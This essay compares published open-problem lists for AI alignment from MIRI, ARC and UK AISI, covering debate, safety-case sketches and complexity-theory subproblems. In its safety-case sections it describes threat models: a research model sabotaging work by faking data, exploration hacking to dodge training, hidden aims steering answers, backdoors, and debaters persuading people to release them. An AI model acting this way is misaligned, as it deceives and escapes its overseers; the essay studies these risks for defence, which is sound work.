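# Published Open-Problem Lists as a Way to Direct Theorists Toward AI Alignment

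## What a published problem list is for, and the three compared here

A problem list is a set of unsolved questions that someone publishes to influence what other researchers work on. Mathematicians have written such lists for more than a century. David Hilbert presented ten problems to the International Congress of Mathematicians in Paris in 1900 and later printed 23. The Simons Foundation's *Hilbert's 23 Problems at ICM 2026* (2026) reports that the programme of the 2026 congress included two lectures on problems from that list. In low-dimensional topology, the study of knots and of spaces with up to four dimensions, two lists that Rob Kirby compiled guided the field for decades. The American Institute of Mathematics article *The Importance of a Problem List* (2026) reports that a third list in the series has close to 400 problems.

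Organisations that work on AI alignment have adopted the practice of publishing open problems. The Alignment Project, a research fund that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) set up in 2025, defines alignment roughly as building AI systems that operate according to human goals, without unintended or harmful behaviour. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) issued a research agenda in 2014, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for work on a single problem in 2022, and AISI published problem lists in 2025. All three wanted theorists to work on questions that most theorists had never heard of.

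### Why publish problems when one could hire

An organisation that worries about alignment may know precisely which theorem its argument lacks, but the people best able to prove it often hold university posts in complexity theory or game theory and choose their own questions. UK AISI designed its May 2025 research agenda to address this mismatch. It planned to state gaps in safety arguments as well-defined problems within existing fields, then find and fund researchers who had the right expertise but were not working on alignment. AISI judged most of the problems to be modular, meaning that a theorist could understand and work on one without understanding the whole argument. It also thought there were enough problems for the number of alignment theorists to grow tenfold.

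AISI also wrote the problems down because which problem matters most depends on what everyone else is doing, and no individual researcher can easily see that. Left alone, researchers drift towards problems that are theoretically appealing or easy to test.

It is uncertain how much a list can change what researchers choose to work on, and some of the evidence comes from biomedicine. Myers's *The Elasticity of Science* (2020) used data from the US National Institutes of Health to estimate how scientists respond when a funder invites applications on a set topic. It took a substantial amount of money to move a scientist even slightly from their existing subject. Similarity to a scientist's earlier work mattered far more than the size of the fund. Being in the top percentile of similarity mattered roughly 100 times as much as being at the 80th, according to the American Economic Association's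 *Nudging science in new directions* (2020). Myers thought such calls could still be worth the money, since they may attract more productive scientists, whose work more than repays the extra cost. Mathematicians may also take less money to move than people with laboratories to convert. But if the pattern carries over at all, whoever writes a problem list probably gains more by translating a problem into the reader's own field than by raising the prize. The Alignment Project arranged its list this way, as discipline-specific questions, and suggested that readers skip to their own area.

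Solving a problem from a famous list brings prestige in pure mathematics that alignment can't yet offer. Topologists regard solving one of Kirby's problems as a signature achievement and usually mention it in their papers. Mathematicians who solved one of Hilbert's joined what his student Hermann Weyl called the "honors class". Discussion after Hilbert's 1900 address was desultory, and the historian Jeremy Gray attributes the list's standing partly to Hilbert's own reputation and to Göttingen, then the leading place to do mathematics. A young institute with questions about AI is less well known, so it has to offer money or a persuasive account of why the answers matter. Solving a Kirby problem also fulfills the purpose of the list, while a complexity theorist's solution to an alignment problem does so only if it helps to make an AI system safe.

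Some of the people behind AISI's lists have since turned to hiring. In 2026 Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, and other members of its Alignment Team founded Resolution, a nonprofit that aims to have 40 to 80 staff within two years. They argue that science moves fastest when talented people who share context talk regularly in the same building. If separate organisations exchange ideas every six months and superintelligence is a few years away, they will have only a handful of exchanges before it arrives. The founders also say that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and that people learn this judgment through long experience and mentoring. This limits what a published list can do, because its readers see the finished questions but learn little of the judgment used to produce them.

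Resolution's founders expect one research area to set problems for another. Their example is work on heuristic arguments, which estimate how a mathematical object behaves without proving it. This work has produced conjectures that complexity theorists elsewhere may be able to settle. Publishing seems to suit questions that make sense to people outside the group, while hiring seems better for the earlier work of finding those questions.

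### The three lists

MIRI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, released its agenda, *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), in December 2014. It poses "technical problems" under six topics, including decision theory, the learning of human values, and logical uncertainty (reasoning about facts that follow from what one knows but that one has not had time to deduce). One problem is to identify the induction problem an agent faces when it is part of the environment it is learning about. Many entries require a definition or a theory more than a proof. MIRI offered no money. It gave readers the agenda, which closes with a "call to arms", and the six supporting papers named in MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview*.

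ARC, also a nonprofit, ran its contest in early 2022 on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of training a model to report what it knows, including where humans cannot check the answer. Suppose a model predicts what a camera will show, and someone has replaced the camera's feed with a convincing simulation. The model may represent the tampering internally even though people watching the screen see nothing wrong. ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* asked for a training strategy that survived all the counterexamples ARC had described so far. ARC offered $5,000 for any proposal that forced it to find a new counterexample, and up to $50,000 for one that was new to ARC and either looked promising enough or took a new idea to break. What qualified was at ARC's discretion. ARC said that a major purpose of the contest was to help people understand the problem well enough to start contributing.

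AISI, a government body, published two lists in 2025. The one in its May agenda grew out of a draft safety argument and separates empirical problems from theoretical ones. The longer list accompanied the launch of the Alignment Project in August and runs from the most theoretical disciplines to the most empirical. A typical entry in The Alignment Project's *Computational Complexity Theory* has a summary, a paragraph on why the problem matters and a set of subproblems. Some subproblems are very narrow, such as whether one factor in a published bound can be removed. Others are open-ended, such as which formal definitions of honesty might be useful. The Alignment Project offered grants of £50,000 to £1 million, computing credits, and an AISI researcher to discuss the work with.

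| Publisher | Date | What it asked for | What it offered | What earned the money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | December 2014 | Definitions and theories under six topics | An agenda and six supporting papers | No money on offer |
| ARC | Early 2022 | A training strategy that no known counterexample defeats | Prizes of $5,000 to $50,000 | An idea already worked out |
| AISI | May and August 2025 | Answers to problems from several disciplines, many of them about debate | Grants of £50,000 to £1 million, computing credits, advice | A plan of work |

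### Safety cases, debate and the human judge

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. Other industries used them before AI developers did. UK AISI's *Safety cases at AISI* quotes the UK Ministry of Defence's Defence Standard 00-56, which requires the argument to be "compelling, comprehensible, and valid" for a given application in a given environment. In 2024 AISI judged that nobody could yet write a full safety case for systems much more capable than those of the day, because every method such a case might cite rested on open research questions. People can instead write a safety case sketch, which is a draft with its gaps marked. AISI took its first problems from the gaps in a sketch for a training method called debate.

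*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for a person to judge directly. Two systems see a question, state their answers, and argue opposite sides by taking turns making short statements. A human judge, weaker than the systems, then decides which of them said the most true and useful things. Suppose the question is where to go on holiday, and one system answers Alaska and the other Bali. The first says that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The human has to judge only the point on which the exchange ends, not every argument about every destination. After training, users can take the opening answer and skip the debate. The proposal depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie in this game, which Irving and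 colleagues treated as a claim to test in each setting.

To see what such a judge could check in principle, they replaced the human with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. P is the class of yes-or-no questions that an algorithm of this kind can answer by itself. PSPACE is the class of questions that an algorithm can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, and nearly all complexity theorists believe that it is far larger than P. Write q for the question, x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on for the debaters' alternating statements, and H for the judge. The debater who argues for "yes" and speaks first can force a win exactly when

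∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1,

that is, when some opening statement exists such that, for every reply, some further statement exists, and so on until the judge says yes. With polynomially many turns, formulas of this shape express every question in PSPACE. So under optimal play a judge limited to P can settle any of them.

Counting primes shows how the judge can do so little work. There are six primes up to 16. Suppose Alice claims there are seven, with four between 1 and 8. That commits her to three between 9 and 16, where there are only two, so Bob points to that half. Alice says, correctly, that one of the three lies between 9 and 12, so she must find two between 13 and 16. Bob points there, and two more halvings leave her defending the claim that 15, say, is prime, which is all the judge has to check. For primes up to 2ⁿ, the same procedure takes about n rounds, although there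 are 2ⁿ numbers in the range. Irving and colleagues described these results only as analogies. The theorem assumes perfect play by debaters with unlimited computing power, which no training process achieves.

Later papers represent the human as an oracle, a black box that answers a yes-or-no question in a single step. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), the oracle is a function from n-bit strings to {0, 1} that the debaters and the verifier can query, and each query represents asking a person to judge one question. Theorists can then measure human effort by counting queries, without modelling how people reach their judgments. The model also treats the oracle's answers as the ground truth, so a proof in it gives no protection on questions where people are reliably wrong. AISI lists systematic human error as a separate problem.

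### Three tests

Someone who has to write, fund or judge a problem list would want to know three things about the earlier ones.

1. Did outside theorists come? An outside theorist is a mathematician, computer scientist or economist who had not worked on alignment before meeting the list.
2. Did they produce usable results? A usable result is a theorem, definition or counterexample that changes a step in an argument that some AI system is safe.
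3. Did the wording of the problems determine what people solved?

The number of applicants is weak evidence of interest from outsiders. Some applicants already work on alignment, and others may add the word "alignment" to a project they would have done anyway. Myers found that scientists mostly answer the calls closest to their existing work, which makes the second possibility likely. Better evidence would be a researcher with no earlier alignment papers who takes up a recognisable problem from the list and is still working on such problems a year or two later.

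The prover-estimator paper has a history of roughly this kind. In its protocol, one debater breaks a claim into subclaims and the other assigns probabilities to them. An early preprint had an error in the main theorem, which Lijie Chen of UC Berkeley and Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun of UT Austin found and fixed, and they are now co-authors. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a new protocol that the three then designed with Jonah Brown-Cohen of Google DeepMind. Repairing a proof and then designing a new protocol shows far more commitment than filling in an application form. It does not establish that the three were new to alignment, or that a list drew them in rather than a conversation with a colleague.

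Counting papers misleads in a different way, because a theorem can be correct, new and interesting to its own field without changing any safety argument. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) studies how many bits a judge must inspect to decide a debate correctly. It proves that a number of bits proportional to log n, where n is the input's length, is enough for every problem that debate can efficiently decide. Someone arguing that human oversight is practical could use this result, though the theorem assumes all-powerful debaters. The paper also proves that any function with a circuit of size s needs at most log s + 3 such bits, so a problem in P that needed log n + 6 would require circuits of size at least 8n. The best lower bound known for such problems is about 5n. Complexity theorists would welcome such a problem, but it is hard to name a step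 in a safety case that it would change.

Anyone claiming a usable result should therefore state which step of the argument it affects, what the argument assumed there before, and what it assumes now. The correction to the prover-estimator theorem can meet that standard. The theorem requires stability, which means that the answer to a question does not depend on small errors in its sub-answers. The faulty version defined stability using conditional probabilities of the subclaims, and the corrected one uses their marginal probabilities. Anyone who based a safety case on the old theorem now has to defend a different assumption. A proof that some method cannot work would also count, because it removes a step from the argument.

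The effect of wording is the hardest of the three to establish, because nobody can rerun the episode with the problem phrased differently. In mathematics, Hilbert's sixth problem, which asked for axioms for physics, was vague enough that Andrey Kolmogorov's work on probability could settle one part of it. Yu Deng, Zaher Hani and Xiao Ma recently settled another part by deriving the behaviour of fluids from the motion of atoms. When the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for each of its Millennium Problems in 2000, it needed statements that left no room for dispute about what would count as a solution. But even a precise question can get an unsatisfying answer. Hilbert's first problem asks whether there is an infinity between the size of the whole numbers and the size of the real numbers. Kurt Gödel and Paul Cohen showed that the usual axioms cannot decide it, and some set theorists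 are still looking for better axioms.

For the alignment lists, the evidence has to come from comparing each published question with its eventual answer. Solvers may have answered the question as written, changed a definition first, or skipped the vaguer entries. In August 2025 the Alignment Project asked whether the stability condition in prover-estimator debate was the right notion and whether a better definition existed. By October 2026 Li and colleagues had related stability to fractional block sensitivity, a quantity that complexity theorists already knew how to work with. Their result closely matches the question, though they might have reached it without the list.

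The same paper shows more clearly how the phrasing of a problem can limit what theorists can prove. All earlier theory on debate had modelled human judgment as a black-box oracle. Li and colleagues proved that, for the class of problems they study, no protocol restricted to black-box queries can do substantially better than theirs. To do so, theorists will have to add an assumption about the structure of human judgments that the usual statement of the problem leaves out.

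## Deriving a problem list from a safety argument

AISI found its 2025 problems by drafting an argument that one particular AI system was safe and looking for the steps it could not defend. Pfau (2025), in *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, explained the idea in a talk that April. A team starts with the claim that a model is safe to use on some range of problems and splits it into the smaller claims that would have to hold. It keeps splitting until it reaches "crisp theoretical statements or clean evaluations", which many researchers can attempt in parallel. The procedure has four steps:

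1. Sketch a safety case for a specific system in a specific setting.
2. Mark the steps that nobody can yet defend.
3. Restate each gap as a question in an existing field.
4. Publish the question together with the assumptions a solver may use.

### Sketching the case

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues published *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* in May 2025, alongside AISI's agenda. It describes a hypothetical company that does AI research using a language model somewhat better at the job than people. One copy of the model answers developers' questions and cannot run code. Another works in a datacentre with no outside connection. Developers send this second copy a question and let it run for perhaps 12 hours, in which it does work that would take a person one or two weeks. It returns something like a research paper, and the developers then reset the datacentre. The main worry is that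 the model sabotages the research, for instance by faking data.

This setting makes the argument easier. A few bad answers can do only limited damage there, so the company has to show that errors are rare and does not have to rule them out. It trains the model through debate, and the case for safety rests on four claims:

1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game, meaning that neither debater could do much better by adopting a different policy.
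2. In any such equilibrium, the system gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction ε′ of cases.
3. During deployment the error rate stays below a somewhat higher limit, ε, because training continues.
4. A system with error rate ε cannot cause an unacceptable outcome in this setting.

The last claim rests on a calculation. Suppose that sabotage takes at least Z bad actions and that a model with error rate ε takes n actions between resets. It will make about εn errors, and Buhl and colleagues treat each one as if a hostile and highly competent agent had chosen it. The company then has to show that εn is well below Z. With 10,000 actions and an error rate of one in 1,000, the model would make about ten errors, so the company would have to show that sabotage takes far more than ten bad actions. The calculation fails if the model can coordinate with copies of itself from other runs.

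The second claim is an asymptotic guarantee, a proof that a training process yields a specified property if it is given enough data, time and model capacity. The first claim provides evidence that real training came close enough for the proof to apply. Pfau presented this combination as a compromise between testing on datasets, which cannot cover every case in advance, and proving that a model obeys its specification on every possible input, which looks too hard. UK AISI chose honesty as the property to guarantee because it is easier to define than other parts of alignment and people can sometimes check it. In the sketch, honesty means only giving correct answers.

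### Marking the gaps

Buhl and colleagues drew the whole argument as a diagram. Each claim must lead either to smaller claims or to a box of evidence, and red ovals mark "defeaters", possible facts that would undermine the evidence. The diagram therefore shows where a piece of the argument is missing.

Two evidence boxes are blank. One concerns exploration hacking, in which a model deliberately avoids a high-reward strategy so that training never reinforces it. This box should hold evidence that exploration hacking is the main way training could settle somewhere other than the intended equilibrium, which Buhl and colleagues describe as mostly a hunch. The other box concerns stability, the condition that the prover-estimator theorem requires.

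Some of the filled boxes are weak too. To support the claim that training can find the equilibrium in a reasonable time, the sketch cites a theorem about games whose strategies fit in a table, but the strategies in a debate between language models do not fit in one. Other boxes describe evidence that researchers would still have to collect, such as results from trial debates in mathematics, where they could compare people's judgments with known answers. Buhl and colleagues did not think anyone could yet make a strong argument for alignment from their sketch.

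At several points the diagram also needs a claim that nothing important has been overlooked. One such claim is that the sketch covers every important way even an exhaustive debate could reach false answers, and the proposed evidence is that enough people have tried to break the argument. No theorem can establish that the sketch is complete, so anyone who derives a problem list from it will miss any problem it leaves out.

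### Restating a gap for another field

AISI's work on exploration hacking shows how much restating a problem can change it. A mathematician can't prove that a model isn't scheming, because scheming has no agreed definition. Buhl and colleagues asked instead for evidence that the model is not passing up substantial reward on a clearly defined objective. Pfau then approached that question through learning theory. Theorems guarantee that the usual training method converges efficiently when the quantity it minimises is convex, and so has no local minimum worse than the global one, but for neural networks this quantity is not convex. Pfau suggested using singular learning theory, which is closer to how neural networks behave, to study whether a model's performance survives the right small changes to its weights.

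Pfau also restated the gap for researchers who study the insides of models. The problem, which UK AISI calls "eliciting bad contexts", is whether developers can take a model that behaves well on every input they have tried and find nearby inputs on which it would behave badly. UK AISI saw two advantages in treating this as a separate problem. It gives these researchers a goal less demanding than decoding an entire network, and it lets debate theorists work on their own part while assuming that someone else will solve this one.

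AISI said the problems on its May list were not new, but the sketch showed how much a solver had to prove and what the solver could assume. One entry concerns debates in which a single early mistake ruins everything that follows. The existing theorems assume that both debaters know which points are this fragile. The Alignment Project says this assumption is unrealistic for debates in ordinary language, so theorists know to drop it.

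### One gap from the sketch to the list

The claim that the game rewards correct answers is hard to support directly, because developers use debate when they can't check the answers themselves. Buhl and colleagues therefore compare the trained system with an imaginary procedure, M, which works through every possible argument and counterargument and consults a simulated human at the end of each branch. Running M would take far too much computation. A debate follows only one branch, but it can give some evidence about M's result, much as a single game of Go between strong players gives some evidence about which moves were best without anyone playing out the alternatives.

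The claim then has two parts. First, at equilibrium, the system's answers must match those of a slightly perturbed version of M. Second, for most tasks, every slightly perturbed version of M must give true answers.

The main obstacle to matching M is the obfuscated argument, a false argument that is easy to produce but too hard for an equally able opponent to refute. M would expose the flaw by checking everywhere, but a debater who has to find it may fail. Prover-estimator debate avoids this problem, but the resulting system only approximates M. It therefore relies on the stability assumption, which is that small errors in the probabilities the estimator gives to the prover's subclaims do not change the final answer. The evidence box for this assumption is blank.

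Brown-Cohen and colleagues define the assumption as follows in the corrected version of their paper. Let z be the correct answers to the subclaims. Let z′ be any random set of answers in which each one is wrong with probability at most ε. The way of splitting the question is ρ-stable if, for every ε and every such z′,

P[the answer built from z′ differs from the answer built from z] ≤ ρ · ε.

Their example is the question of whether most studies support a drug. If two-thirds do, someone has to discredit a quarter of those, or one-sixth of all the studies, to overturn the majority. If they pick that quarter at random, each supporting study is wrong with probability 1/4 and the answer flips every time, so ρ is 4. If only 50 of 99 studies support the drug, discrediting any one of the 50 is enough, and the same arithmetic gives a ρ of 50. A proof in which each of 1,000 steps must be right has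 a ρ of 1,000. So stability is plausible when many pieces of evidence point the same way, but not for long chains of deduction.

If stability fails, the method becomes less useful but not necessarily less safe, since the protocol returns no answer to an unstable question. However, Brown-Cohen and colleagues can make an unstable argument stable by collecting many pieces of evidence for each claim and taking a vote among them. This is safe only if the pieces are independent, and the protocol does not check that they are.

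Six of the 34 subproblems on the Alignment Project's complexity-theory page mention stability. They ask:

- whether the estimator's size must depend on stability in the way the current bound does;
- whether the definition is the right one;
- whether avoiding deliberate mistakes takes less stability than avoiding all mistakes;
- whether theorists can convert unstable arguments into stable ones, as error correction does for computation;
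- which notions of independence would still guarantee stability;
- whether a guarantee of honesty, weaker than one of correctness, would need less of it.

UK AISI's May list adds an experiment to test whether small changes to a debate's inputs alter people's and models' conclusions.

The entry about the definition was well aimed, since the error that outside theorists later corrected in the main theorem came from that definition. The entry described the definition as autoregressive, with each subclaim's probability depending on the ones before it, which introduced an overhead of 2^q for q subclaims. The correction did not remove this overhead, and the revised bound on the estimator's size contains a factor of 2^(3q). Li and colleagues tied stability to fractional block sensitivity, so a developer now has a well-understood number to estimate. Filling the blank box requires knowing whether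 that number is small for the questions an AI research agent would face, and only experiments can settle that.

### Sorting the 34 complexity-theory problems

The complexity-theory page has nine headings. Eight cover the 34 numbered subproblems, and the ninth, "moonshots", has only a general question and some reading. The table sorts the subproblems by what a solver would have to produce first. Requests for a protocol with stated properties are in the first column because the solver has to prove that such a protocol exists.

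| Heading | Statement to prove or refute | Definition to find | Open-ended or empirical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate protocols | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Independence of evidence | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Prover-verifier games | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Small circuits on top of heuristic functions | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Provably correct vs provably honest | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Unexploitable search | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Backdoors | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Heuristic arguments | 1 | 0 | 1 |
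| Moonshots | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **9** | **11** | **14** |

Another reader might classify four or five of these entries differently, partly because some contain several requests. One contains a conjecture, a request for assumptions under which the conjecture would fail, and the question about the definition of stability. It counts once here, as a conjecture.

That conjecture is the clearest example of a statement to settle. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an estimator only moderately larger than the prover can compete with it in the debate. Their proof builds the estimator step by step in a process that resembles training, but each step needs the true answers, which take exponential time to compute. Nobody knows how to find such an estimator efficiently. AISI suspects that exponential time is unavoidable and asks theorists to "prove the claim, or find a counterexample". The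 answer would matter to the safety case because a real training run has to find the estimator.

One open problem is "What formal definitions of honesty might be useful?" When the debaters cannot establish an answer to a question, the current theorems allow debate to return anything. AISI would like a guarantee that it returns the model's best guess. AISI's first attempt at a definition requires, roughly, that no small circuit built from the debater's abilities can do much better than chance at telling correct runs of the reference procedure M from incorrect ones.

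Among the open-ended entries is "Are there good protocols for training a prover?" It gives no indication of what would make a protocol good.

A complexity theorist willing to read one paper could start at once on the exponential-time conjecture, or on the problem of either proving that the bound on the estimator's size is tight or removing one of its factors. Two conjectures from ARC, one about backdoors and one about mathematical coincidences, are also ready to work on. Another problem needs only a little setup. Theorists have shown that some backdoors in AI models are hard to detect, but most encryption needs large circuits, so the problem is to determine whether those hardness results still hold when the top level of the model is a small circuit. All nine of the more precise problems build on already published definitions or theorems.

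Starting immediately was risky in August 2025 because the main theorem of the prover-estimator paper still contained an error. When a list sends theorists to a two-month-old preprint, they also have to check it. That worked out well here, but a less patient theorist might have given up on the topic.

A theorist can invent a definition alone, but only someone who knows the safety argument can tell whether it serves its purpose, so the 11 requests for definitions call for a conversation first. The entries on unexploitable search are an example. If a task has many equally good answers, a model could choose among them in a way that serves a hidden aim, and AISI asks for a proof that the model makes no "use" (AISI's quotation marks) of this freedom. AISI does rule out one easy idea, accepting only answers whose text has a certain hash value (a short code computed from the text). The model could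 keep rewording its preferred answer until it had that value. A newcomer can learn a good deal about what AISI wants from a failed attempt like this, but few of the other entries include one.

The open-ended entries need even more discussion. A researcher who asks whether the core scheme of prover-verifier games can "be improved" might work for a year without knowing whether AISI would accept the result as an answer.

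### The learning-theory and economics pages

UK AISI's *Learning Theory* is longer and less closely tied to the safety argument, with nearly 60 numbered subproblems under eight headings. AISI labelled just over half of them as established and the rest as new questions on which it knew of no earlier work. These labels are useful to someone choosing a project, and the complexity page has no consistent equivalent. Three entries come directly from the debate sketch: whether learning theory can detect that training has stopped at a local minimum, how to hold the error rate at ε after deployment, and how to limit what a system can do in the remaining ε of cases. Many others have no visible connection to it. For example, explaining why batch normalisation, a common trick for training neural networks, works so well would be interesting, but it is hard to say which step of a safety case it would change.

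A few of the learning-theory problems are as precise as anything on the complexity page. In one, what people care about depends on a state of the world that the AI never observes directly. The problem is to determine when the AI could identify the true reward from its observations and a few human labels and, when it could not, whether it could still find upper and lower limits on the reward tight enough to rule out catastrophic actions.

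UK AISI's *Economic Theory and Game Theory* has 14 subproblems under four headings, and several start from a result economists already know. In 2015 Gabriel Carroll showed that linear contracts are optimal for an employer who does not know everything the employee could do. The result assumes that no available action, such as sabotage, could severely harm the employer. AISI points out that nobody should assume this about an AI, and asks for the best contract when safety trades off against usefulness. Another subproblem starts from Kamenica and Gentzkow's 2011 model of persuasion, in which a sender tries to manipulate a receiver. AISI asks whether the receiver could get more information out of a deceptive AI by restricting the form of its messages.

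These are modelling questions, so an economist would have to make several choices before there was anything to prove. They are still probably easier for an outsider to approach than most of the complexity problems, because each pairs a familiar theorem with an assumption that fails for AI. The reader can start there without a long introduction to debate.

### Criticisms and replies

AISI anticipated the complaint that the lists give far more attention to debate than to anything else. The Alignment Project tells readers not to take the level of detail as a sign of importance. It says that much of the variation comes from which areas AISI's teams and their collaborators had worked on, and that it planned to bring the other areas up to the same standard. It also welcomed proposals on problems not on the list.

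The introduction's disclaimer about priorities is honest, but it probably has little effect on which problems theorists choose. Six of the nine precise problems on the complexity page are about debate, so a theorist looking for a question with a definite answer will mostly find debate questions.

In a friendly comment on the forum version of AISI's agenda, one commenter objected to the framing. The commenter did not expect debate to work and pointed out that AISI could as well have asked what would make learning from human feedback or model-based reinforcement learning work. The commenter's main point, though, was that even an unpromising framing can lead to subproblems of wider use. The commenter divided AISI's problems into theorems about particular debate ideas and attempts to formalise vague notions, and suggested that a third group was missing. Some notions, such as systematic human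 error, may be too large to define first and apply later, so researchers would have to study how an AI could build them up safely.

Geoffrey Irving replied for UK AISI that the grouping was reasonable and agreed that it mattered for some of the results to be independent of debate. In a few sentences, he also supplied a model of human error that the May list had left out. The model assumes that people are wrong on some unknown fraction ε of questions, and the task is to design a protocol that reports uncertainty whenever the choice of that fraction could flip the answer. This is still a strong assumption about people, but it makes a vague worry specific enough for a theorist to work on.

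Pfau had made the stronger claim that the same subproblems would matter even if debate were replaced with another way of supervising AI. The complexity page only partly supports this. Fourteen of its 34 subproblems refer to debate or rely on the prover-estimator paper, so 20 would still matter if researchers abandoned debate. But only three of the nine precise subproblems are among those 20, and two of the three are ARC's conjectures. AISI's problems became precise mainly where it had chosen a particular protocol.

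AISI also criticised its own first list. It wrote in May that many of the entries were "not concrete enough to work on yet" and promised to improve them. This sits awkwardly with its statement in the same document that there were now many well-defined problems relevant to alignment. The August page shows how far three months of work got:

- In May AISI asked for a weaker accuracy requirement in a proof that it had not yet published, so no outsider could begin. By August the paper was out and the entry named the theorem.
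- The request for a definition of honesty gained a candidate definition, written in the notation of the same paper.
- The request for theorems that make unstable arguments stable gained a comparison with error correction. It still asks for results in "the natural language context", for which it offers no formal model.

The first two became workable because AISI and its collaborators had published some of their own mathematics. Anyone planning a similar list should probably budget for doing the mathematics as well as writing the list.

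The most serious objection is that the pieces may be no easier than the whole. A commenter on UK AISI's forum version of the sketch argued that it pushes most of the difficulty into exploration hacking. Suppose the AI knows a password that people could verify instantly but that training would never find by chance. A complete solution would have to make the AI reveal the password, along with anything else it knows that people could check. The commenter thought this contained most of the difficulty of alignment. Irving had said in the earlier exchange that the exercise made exploration hacking look like a larger share of the problem than he had thought, which he found encouraging because it might be tractable. Both therefore see exploration hacking as a large part of the problem, but they differ on whether stating it as a question about unclaimed reward makes it easier. If it does not, a theorist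 who chooses this entry as a modular subproblem has taken on something close to the original problem.

Another commenter doubted that the setting would stay low-stakes, since the debaters might persuade people to let them out. One author agreed that this was the sketch's weakest part. The team had spent less time on this part because they eventually wanted an argument for high-stakes settings, and that argument would look quite different.

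Commenters also discussed at length whether every gap has a field that could work on it. The sketch needs reliable human judgments, and one commenter worried that debates would lead people into philosophical questions they had never considered, where they reason slowly and often go wrong. AISI might try to formalise those areas, but the commenter could think of no formal solution to a philosophical problem that had held up well enough to build into an AI. A member of the team replied that people knew roughly where Newton's theory had been tested long before they had relativity, and that a debate could likewise conclude that current theories can't settle a question. This would limit what people could safely ask the AI, and the team member accepted that the limit would be fatal if competition between AI systems rewarded whoever used the better theory first.

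## A list without money attached: the MIRI agenda of 2014

AISI could derive its problems from a safety case because language models already existed and could produce arguments. MIRI had no such system to describe, so Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, asked what people would need to understand before building any machine smarter than themselves, whether in ten years or a hundred. MIRI gave the agenda this title in 2016 to distinguish it from a second agenda, which was on machine learning.

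### Four criteria and six topics

Soares and Fallenstein chose problems that met four criteria:

- Someone could make progress on the problem immediately, without a working design for an advanced AI.
- Few people were studying it. They left out program verification, which they considered crucial, because it already had a lively research community.
- A solution would help to make AI systems aligned in particular, and not just more intelligent.
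- Nobody could safely leave it to later AI systems. An AI that gains from deceiving its programmers can't be relied on to design the safeguard against deception, though it would have good reason to improve its own vision.

MIRI's choice of uncrowded problems probably made recruiting harder, given Myers's finding about familiar subjects, because a problem that no field studies isn't close to anyone's existing work. AISI later chose problems that existing fields already study.

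It is also hard to say which problems help alignment in particular. Soares and Fallenstein conceded that decision theory and logical uncertainty sound like general AI research, and that progress on them might make AI more capable. But they argued that people might build a very intelligent system out of heuristics they didn't understand, but were unlikely to get an aligned one that way.

MIRI modeled the kind of answer it wanted on computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because a position does not dictate the next move. Claude Shannon resolved the puzzle in 1950 by describing the game as a tree of possible moves that a program could search. Searching the whole tree would take far too long, but programmers now knew what their shortcuts had to approximate. MIRI wanted a similar description of reasoning in general. Chess may be too favorable a comparison,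 since engineers needed a great deal of trial and error as well as theory to build bridges and aircraft.

| Topic | What it studies | One open question |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic world-models | How an agent can learn about a world that contains the agent | What counts as a simple hypothesis when every candidate world has to include the agent? |
| Decision theory | What makes an action the best one available | If a program had chosen differently, what would its copies have done? |
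| Logical uncertainty | How to reason about consequences that would take too long to work out | What starting probabilities should a limited reasoner give to mathematical statements? |
| Vingean reflection | How an agent can trust a successor smarter than itself | How can it trust a successor that reasons as it does without running into paradoxes of self-reference? |
| Error tolerance | How to build agents that let people correct them | Can an agent switch goals on demand without having a reason to cause or prevent the switch? |
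| Value learning | How a system can learn what its operators want | How can it detect the respects in which its training examples give no information? |

The agenda contains 14 "technical problems" and one "philosophical problem", all of them questions rather than conjectures to prove or refute. The decision theory entry shows how much a solver had to settle first. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. Suppose a program plays this game against an exact copy of itself. The copies must make the same choice, so cooperating is better. Standard causal reasoning still leads to betrayal, because neither copy's action can physically affect the other's. A better theory would have to account for the logical link between the copies' choices. But it is unclear what counts as a copy. Soares and Fallenstein asked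 what to do about an opponent that runs the same algorithm in another programming language, or that makes the same choice only 98% of the time.

### Who came

MIRI mainly offered newcomers things to read: the agenda, its supporting papers, and an annotated bibliography of research up to January 2015. It also ran workshops, helped fund local groups called MIRIx, and in 2015 opened the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, where researchers publicly posted unfinished results.

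In 2016 MIRI told the grantmaker Open Philanthropy that it also wanted to put $5 million into prizes for answers to open technical questions, but only after it had secured a budget of $3 million to $4 million a year and two years of reserves. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) later offered prizes for work on its Eliciting Latent Knowledge (ELK) problem.

Some able people from outside MIRI worked on its problems. Ramana Kumar was a major contributor to HOL, a system for checking proofs by computer. He and Fallenstein got HOL to reason about proofs in a copy of itself, which a program would need to do before it could verify its own replacement. The Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit, funded the follow-up. Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician at UCLA, took part in the Los Angeles MIRIx group, then joined MIRI's staff and stayed until 2024. Will Sawin worked with Abram Demski on logical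 uncertainty in 2013, before the agenda appeared, then made his career in number theory.

The evidence about how many people stayed comes from a handful of careers like these. They suggest that MIRI gained most when it hired someone or worked with them directly. It is much harder to find a mathematician who read the agenda at a university, solved one of its problems there and then took up another problem.

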